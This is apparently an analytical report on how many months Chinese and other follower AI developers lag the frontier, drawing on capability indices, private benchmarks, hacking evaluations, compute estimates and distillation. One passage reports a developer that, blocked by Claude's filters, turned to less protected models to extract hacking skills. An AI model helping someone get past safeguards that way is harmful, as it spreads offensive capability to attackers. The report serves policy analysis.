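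Independent commentators mostly take a position between the two. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's answers give reasoning training a very good start but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones with plenty of their own data. Strong open-weight models can now serve as teachers too, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today*, so a developer cut off from Claude and GPT could still distill from those.

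These are informed opinions rather than experimental results. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with a rival model's answers and one without. Only the developers could run this test at this scale, and none of the accused developers has published one.

### What distillation transfers poorly

A model trained on another model's outputs can't learn from them what the other model won't produce. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on finding ways to exploit known flaws in Chrome. K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and the American models completed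 28.5.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters kept advanced hacking out of those answers. That would fit the scores, but a simpler explanation could also fit them, which is that Moonshot put less work into hacking than into programming. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test measured abilities that ordinary customers can't use.

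Later events suggest that a barrier of this kind is temporary. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the filters, and turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it considered less protected. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reported. Filters on one company's model may do little if a competitor's model answers the same requests. Anthropic also found in experiments that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges that barely mention those subjects, because better general reasoning helps across subjects.

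A model's answers reveal much less about how its developer built it. A rival can learn from Claude's outputs what a good solution to a programming task looks like, but not which data mixture Anthropic chose, how it keeps thousands of chips busy or which experiments failed. A company that relies on distillation may also miss the practice that would prepare it for the next change of method. Cohen and Levinthal saw the same danger in cutting research.

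Timing also limits distillation, because nobody can distil a model before its owner gives outsiders access to it. While OpenAI was keeping o1 secret, a departing researcher could have told a rival that the approach worked, but no rival could have collected o1's answers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. If leading companies keep their best models internal for longer, followers will get older knowledge from distillation, and people who have worked with the unreleased models will become more valuable to them.

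AI models may nevertheless begin to replace some of the know-how that followers now get by hiring. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and study model designs, and that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Companies would once have turned to an experienced engineer from a leading company for that kind of help.

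## Measured gaps between leading and following developers

The times rivals took to match GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 each cover only one model. To estimate how far behind a developer usually is, evaluators score many models on one scale and look up when the leader first reached the follower's level. The best-known estimates come from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, the British AI Security Institute (AISI), and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their estimates for 2026 range from about four to about eight months. Much of the variation comes from differences in which tests they use and when they count a follower as having caught up.

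### Putting models on one scale

A percentage score means little outside the test that produced it. New models also outgrow old tests, so models from different years may have few tests in common. CAISI's solution is item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty b. The model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between them:

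chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability. It solves about 73% of tasks that are one unit easier and 27% of tasks that are one unit harder.

CAISI estimates the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Suppose model A solves half of a set of equally hard tasks and model B solves 90% of them. A's odds of success are even and B's are nine to one, which makes B about 2.2 units more capable. Model C was tested only on a set of harder tasks, and B and C each solve half of those. C must then be as capable as B, and about 2.2 units more capable than A, even though A and C never attempted the same task.

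CAISI's charts scale these units so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's spring 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time.

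Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks). It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data and refits the index, so the model scores below all come from the 1 September 2026 edition.

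### How far behind Chinese developers are

For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch took the best Chinese model and counted the time since an American model first beat its score, treating scores within 1 point as equal. This lag averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It peaked at 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, but several have since done so. The table uses Epoch's later scores to show how long each American record since September 2024 stood before a Chinese model matched or beat it.

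| American record | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 8.0 |
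| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.3 |

The average lag is 6.5 months, close to Epoch's seven. The lags since o3 seem to get shorter partly because the table includes only records that a Chinese model had matched by mid-August 2026. By then, GPT-5.4 Pro's record from March 2026 had stood unmatched for more than five months.

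Small changes in a model's score can also greatly change the lag in an individual row, because the frontier moves in jumps. Qwen3 Thinking beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points, and Epoch's margin of error for each model is around 2 points. If Qwen3 had scored 0.2 points lower, a DeepSeek model would have been the first to match Gemini, two months later, and the lag would have been 6.0 months instead of 3.8.

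CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch's scores put V4 Pro just below GPT-5, a lag of 8.5 months.

But eight months probably describes DeepSeek better than China as a whole. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch scores it nearly 2 points higher. American models first reached K2.6's score about five months before its release. The difference in scores between the two Chinese models could be chance, but it changes the estimated lag by more than three months.

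In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the June model to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. CAISI gave no lag in months, but the models' release dates are about six months apart. The lag was about seven months by Epoch's scores. Kimi K3 followed in July with the shortest lag of these Chinese models. It scored 157.3, a level an American model had first reached 4.4 months earlier.

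### Public tests and private ones

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look much closer to the frontier. They suggested that it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's results show where the other six months came from:

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% |
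| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing known software problems | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model beat or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, but it was 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and only a few outside organisations may have seen the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, and those questions can't end up in the training data by accident.

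The hacking challenges are public, so secrecy can be only part of the explanation. DeepSeek's report also did not include any of these three tests, and a developer that chooses which results to publish will tend to choose flattering ones, even if it does nothing improper in training. CAISI, by contrast, committed to its full set of tests before seeing the results.

GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

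American followers may have the same weakness. Meta looked much further behind the leader in October, after Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or answers.

Because PortBench is private, outsiders can't check it for mistakes. CAISI also belongs to a government that sees China as a competitor, which could bias its results. CAISI and Epoch agree closely on V4 Pro, which makes serious bias less likely. But Epoch relies on public benchmarks, and warns that its estimates may understate the lag of open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

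### When has a follower caught up?

Epoch also measures how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average capability gap of 8 points. These two figures don't seem to fit together. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of

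8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for catching up. To see how much chance affects the scores, Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the samples. It can therefore count as caught up even if it scores lower and is very probably worse. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grows from four months to six.

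Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.0 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.1 the previous November, so K2.6 was five months behind by the strict rule. If K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of the samples, the two count as level, and the lag is measured from the next record, set by GPT-5.2 Pro in December, which makes it 4.3 months. If K2.6 also passes the 5% test against GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag drops to about two and a half months.

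Rounding can account for the remaining month. A gap of 7.5 points would round up to 8, but the corresponding lag of 6.4 months would round down to six.

Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to the most likely one. Six months is the better estimate of how long a lead lasts. Under the 5% rule, noisier benchmark results also shorten the measured lag, because they make it harder to show that the leader is better.

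The increase from 3.5 months to four doesn't show that open-weight models are losing ground. The later figure is well within the earlier one's margin of error, and Epoch switched from averaging over levels of capability in October to averaging over days in May.

The 5% rule also helps explain why Epoch found a lag of only 3.5 months for open-weight models but seven months for Chinese models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. Another reason is that some of the best open-weight models used to be American. In the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, so the open-weight lag briefly disappeared while Chinese developers were still behind.

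### Lags between companies

Lags differ widely between companies within a country, which national averages don't show. The table lists each developer's highest-scoring model in Epoch's data up to 13 August 2026. A model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first model from any developer to score at least as high.

| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Points behind the leader | Lag in months |
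|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | Leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | Led at release |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
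| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |

By this measure, the main divide in August was between two American companies and everyone else. Google, xAI and Meta were about as far behind as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The ranking within the middle group means little, because only about 2 points separated Moonshot from Meta and the margins of error overlapped.

The American followers may compare better with the Chinese developers than these results suggest. Google's entry is from its smaller, cheaper Flash line, so it may not be the best model Google could build. The Chinese models would also probably do worse on private tests, although Meta's October result suggests the same may be true of some American models.

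Leads at the very top are much shorter. Since September 2024, OpenAI has set ten of the thirteen records on Epoch's index, Google two and Anthropic one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for 16 days in spring 2025, and its Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days that autumn. Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place on 9 June 2026 and still had it in mid-August, but its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was well within the margin of error.

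A company's position can also change quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, it matched a level that OpenAI had first reached 2.8 months earlier. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and took the lead. Its researchers can't have made up almost three months of work in twelve days, so much of that change must reflect when Anthropic chose to release its models.

Comparing followers with a trend line instead of individual releases can reduce the effect of jumps. CAISI draws these lines through the record-setting models from o1 onwards. Epoch's trend line passes Kimi K3's score in about the second week of February 2026, which gives K3 a lag of 5.1 months, compared with 4.4 months by release dates. A trend line is less sensitive to one company's release schedule, but it assumes that progress is steady.

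### Lags in hacking skills

A developer can be close to the frontier overall and far behind in one field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. The institute had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025.

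The two ends of the 2026 range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it came out.

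Long attacks require a model to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps, so they may reveal weaknesses that don't appear in short tasks. But AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI probably underrates open-weight models slightly, since it didn't look for the best settings for each one.

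A short lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, which widened the capability gap at once. But by the usual method, GLM-5.2 was still four months behind in June, because it had matched the February frontier on the short tasks. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the April jumps as quickly.

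Kimi K3 closed part of the gap a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average in the simulated attack, but still fell far short of the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

The institutes did not convert K3's results into months, but CAISI's scores for other models give a minimum gap. On ExploitBench, which tests models on known flaws in Chrome, K3 scored 32%. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier, scored 41%, so K3 was at least twelve weeks behind on this skill, and perhaps much more. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one of the two assessments and 24% in the other. ExploitBench also has only 41 tasks, and K3's overall hacking score was based on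 it alone. K3 may also have been unusually weak at this kind of work, possibly because of distillation, as The Decoder suggested.

Leading American companies can be level on one hacking skill and far apart on another. Epoch AI describes sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. CAISI's figures partly support them. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the CTF-Archive challenges and Mythos Preview scored 66%, but on ExploitBench GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

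The newest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. The institute tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 24 October, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or about five months if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July.

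This result shows an open-weight model catching up after the April jumps, which answers the question AISI left open in July. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before this result, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so it may have been closer to the frontier than the published model suggests.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

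All these estimates compare models that evaluators can test, so they can leave out important ones such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and thought it so dangerous that the company started a programme costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch's index only includes models with enough public test results, so it has no score for Mythos Preview and in late May put Anthropic nearly three months behind OpenAI. But Mythos Preview had scored 80% on PortBench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 78% and far above Opus 4.8's 61%, so Anthropic was probably not behind at all, at least in programming.

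The lag between what two companies have internally depends on how long each waits before release:

internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower is five months behind by release dates. If the leader keeps its models internal for four months before release and the follower does so for one, the follower is actually eight months behind. If the leader then starts releasing its models after one month, the gap between release dates will also grow to eight months, although neither company's research has changed.

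For o1, the 14-month gap that Buck's account implies is an upper limit, because it doesn't subtract the time DeepSeek took to release R1 after getting it working. If that took two months, DeepSeek was 12 months behind internally.

Public estimates probably understate the lag between developers' internal models, because leaders have more reason than followers to delay release. A leader may hold a model back to test it or to keep its abilities away from attackers and competitors, while a follower gains users by releasing quickly. AISI notes that even Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. Outsiders don't know how long each company waits, so they can't say how many months to add to the public estimates.

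## How much of the gap is due to people rather than chips or copied outputs

If rivals caught up mainly by hiring the leader's researchers, leads would be shorter where researchers move more freely. Nobody can test this cleanly, because no two rivals differ only in whom they hire. Three rough comparisons help: rivals in the same area against rivals across a border, developers short of chips against developers short of experience, and the years before the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods against the years after.

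### Rivals in one city and rivals across a border

By the earlier estimates, a secret that 50 people know takes 7 to 11 months to get from OpenAI or DeepMind to another leading American company, and about nine years to reach China directly. If researchers' moves between employers determine how fast followers catch up, American followers should be much closer to the leader than Chinese ones.

On Epoch AI's index in August 2026, Google, xAI and Meta were an average of 5.8 months behind the frontier, and the Chinese labs Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 5.6 months behind. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, were nearly level with each other. Researcher mobility may have helped keep them close, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. But xAI and Meta also recruited from OpenAI, and they were still about half a year behind.

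Chinese developers do worse on harder tests. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, discusses Artificial Analysis's ranking in early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47, although it had ranked fourth before the index moved to mostly private tests. Yet Meta's Muse Wonder scored only 44 on the new index in October. Meta has a stronger version, but the free movement of researchers had not clearly put it ahead of Moonshot, Kimi's developer, on these tests either.

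Google's result is also some evidence against the view that the gap is due entirely to people. The company lost Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and Jeff Dean between June and August but was level with OpenAI by December. Much of the work on Gemini 4 was probably done before they left, though, so the full effect of their departures may not have appeared yet.

Free movement of researchers is therefore not enough for a follower to catch up, and a follower can stay within about half a year of the leader with very little movement. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of movement, because Chinese developers read each other's published methods and have collected millions of answers from American models, which may have made up for the people they couldn't hire.

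### Developers short of chips and developers short of experience

The shortage of chips in China is severe. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation, together equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

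A single site is a poor guide to a whole country, but national estimates also show a large gap in computing capacity. The writer Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times China's capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio at nine to one.

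American export controls are a large part of the reason for the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Huawei is now mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three times. So even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own memory supply, giving it about as much as Nvidia, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power.

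Export policy could reduce China's chip shortage faster than domestic production could. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chips don't seem to be decisive, because the companies with the most of them don't always lead. xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, was 6.2 months behind in August, the same as DeepSeek. SpaceX may use part of Colossus 2 for other things, but it is hard to argue that xAI needed more hardware than DeepSeek to do equally well. Meta had earlier produced a weak model, Llama 4, despite having 100,000 chips.

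The early records of xAI and Thinking Machines suggest that experience is also insufficient without enough chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek did much better with limited hardware, but they also had large engineering teams and data from other companies' models.

Hiring also depends partly on chips. Wang points out that Chinese researchers come to America partly for more computing power, as well as for talented colleagues and higher pay. A company that buys chips may therefore attract better staff, and crediting the staff with the whole improvement would exaggerate their effect.

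### Are better methods more important than chips?

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point about recent gains, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the 2026 models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier.

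Horinger could manage a training run of that size. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, 81,000 H100s would finish 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Cottier and Bye think the site probably serves many users, so a single developer might not have all of it. But China's chip shortage does not rule out a single training run as large as most of Anthropic's.

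This seems to suggest that people explain more of the gap than chips do, because a researcher can take a method to a new employer but not a data centre. However, Kaplan also considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to find out which methods work, and a final training run uses only part of their computing power.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, originally by Ryan Greenblatt:

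research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems as well as people. Suppose two developers have the same labour, but one has 3.5 times as much research compute. That is Parrack's estimate of a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart. By the formula, the developer with more compute would do research about 1.8 times as fast, close to Parrack's own figure of 1.9. To keep up, the other would need about 2.8 times as much effective labour, which is more than a few hires can provide. If the hires' advice made the whole team 10% more productive, research would speed up by about 5%. Under the steady-gap formula, a follower whose own research runs at half the leader's pace would then cut about ten days from a six-month lag.

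The exponents are rough and are based on the assumption that labour and compute can replace each other fairly smoothly. A recruit who stops a team from pursuing a hopeless design might save far more than 10%.

Better methods also let a follower use fewer chips as time passes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with 3.5 times less compute for a training run could match the leader's model about eight months later, if its methods were as good as anyone's. The Chinese lag is about six months, so a shortage of chips could account for all of it, although developers do not have to scale each training run in proportion to the chips they own.

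Chinese developers seem to have offset part of their compute shortage by becoming more efficient. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that analysts do not regard distillation as the only explanation for these developers' progress. If the developers found better methods themselves, neither hiring nor copying explains that part of their progress.

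### Methods that work only at large scale

A method is less useful to a follower if it pays off only in very large training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the two possibilities with a straight line:

capability = b + k × log(training compute)

Better methods give every developer the same gain if they raise b, but give developers with more compute a larger gain if they raise k. For example, if a new method raises k from 10 to 12, a developer whose log compute is 4 gains 8 points, while one whose log compute is 3 gains 6. For its main estimate, the paper assumes that all progress raises b, but it also examines a change in k.

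Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with experiments on small language models. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9, so some of them overlapped. Even with other improvements from the literature, the total at small scale was below a factor of 100.

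They then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute available in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7. Together, these changes made up 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally.

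The study extrapolates a long way from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and its result is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's performance improves with compute. It also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. But the direction of the result agrees with what happened to the Abu Dhabi team, whose best data mixture in small models looked worst at larger scale.

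Small experiments can miss such methods entirely. A recruit who has seen one succeed at scale can save a new employer a very expensive test. This makes experienced people especially valuable to a company like Meta, which has the chips to use what they know. A university or small start-up may gain almost nothing from learning about the same method. Moonshot and DeepSeek probably fall in between, because they can train very large models but can afford fewer failures.

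Improvements after pretraining may depend less on the size of the original run. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models whose base versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning therefore seem to produce a large share of the gains. Knowledgeable recruits and copied outputs can each help with both methods, so their contributions are hard to separate.

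### Before and after laboratories stopped publishing

Followers did not clearly take longer to match OpenAI's models after it stopped publishing its methods, as they should have if they had depended mainly on its papers. Meta took seven months less to match GPT-4 than it had taken to match GPT-3, and Google took two months more, counting DeepMind's Gopher as Google's match for GPT-3.

The lag for o1 was shorter still, but by then rivals were trying harder, more people had worked at a leading laboratory, and rivals could collect answers from public models, which hardly anyone could do when GPT-3 appeared. Any of these changes could have offset a delay caused by secrecy. The comparison shows that secrecy did not give leaders a long lead, but it doesn't show whether people replaced papers as the main way ideas spread between laboratories.

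Some secrecy is now ending for safety reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). McCandlish likewise accepted that revealing Anthropic's training compute hurt the company competitively. Neither disclosure includes a training recipe, but a follower with enough chips for 10^26 operations can now learn, without hiring someone from Anthropic, that improving its methods may be more urgent than buying many more chips.

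### Why forecasts of a wider gap disagree

Analysts have repeatedly changed their minds about where the American lead is going. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), RAND expected China to match American models that year while the United States kept its compute advantage. That did not happen, since no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by the end of the year. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the lead at about six months (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). A month later Wang put it at six to nine months. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months and pointed to export controls and the American crackdown on distillation.

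Qi also thinks the gap is widening, and suspects that AI systems are speeding up research at the American companies. On Artificial Analysis's new index, Moonshot's best model was 12 points behind the leader in October and 18 behind in December. But a gap in points can grow while the lag in time stays the same, and AISI found a roughly constant gap in its tests of hacking skills between July and the autumn. The change over two months could also just reflect who released a model most recently.

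These arguments concern chips, copied outputs and automated research. A slower flow of people to China could also be a cause, but it would probably take longer to affect the scores.

### When AI does more of the research

Automated research could make individual researchers less important. If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and record the results, more of a company's know-how is in files and models that stay behind when someone leaves. A company with more chips can also run more AI researchers, so each human recruit adds a smaller share of its total research labour.

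METR estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli argues that this is too high, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas will also buy more compute to test them. Counting that additional compute separately cuts AI's share to below half. Under both estimates, AI reduces the share of the acceleration that comes from people working unaided.

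A leader may also extend its lead by using its better AI for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each additional point on Epoch's index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. A leader 5 points ahead would then be about 50% more productive if each company used only its own models. Followers can narrow this difference by using the leader's public models, as Alibaba and SenseTime allegedly did with Claude, but they can't use models the leader hasn't released.

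Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the return would have to reach about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The return is below that now but has been rising, and the data behind both the threshold and the current estimate are uncertain.

There are also good reasons to think some people will matter more. AI agents may be able to do most research tasks but still lack the taste to choose among projects, so progress would be limited by human judgement. Someone who directs a thousand agents may also see more of the company's work than a researcher who once spent months on a single component. That person also knows how the automated laboratory runs, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that this knowledge is sensitive.

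AI could also help leavers use what they remember. Suppose automation cuts the number of people who know a secret from 50 to 10, but raises the share of leavers who can re-create it from 30% to 90%. If 15% of staff leave for rivals each year, the waiting-time formula gives an average wait of about 9 months before the secret leaks, up from 5. Such departures would be rarer, but each person who leaves may take several secrets at once.

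Chips and models probably become more important relative to most researchers, while a few senior people also come to matter more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much research AI performs at the company and how it allocates compute. Similar figures on how many people understand each important project would help show whether know-how is becoming concentrated in fewer people.

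### An estimate in months

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, help from American models, and espionage and returnees. They consider distillation the most worth attention because it may be both influential and possible to reduce, but they don't say how many months each source contributes.

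The steady-gap formula gives a rough estimate of how much researcher movement affects the gap. Parrack's figure of 1.9 implies that a Chinese developer's own research runs at about half the leader's pace. To stay six months behind, such a follower needs a diffusion rate of about 1. The table assumes the same for an American follower.

| | American follower | Chinese follower |
|---|---|---|
| Current lag | 6 months | 6 months |
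| Part of the diffusion rate that comes from departures | 0.36 to 0.57 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Added lag if moves stopped and nothing replaced them | 3.4 to 8 months | 0.2 to 0.8 months |
| Added lag if other channels replaced half the loss | 1.3 to 2.4 months | 0.1 to 0.4 months |

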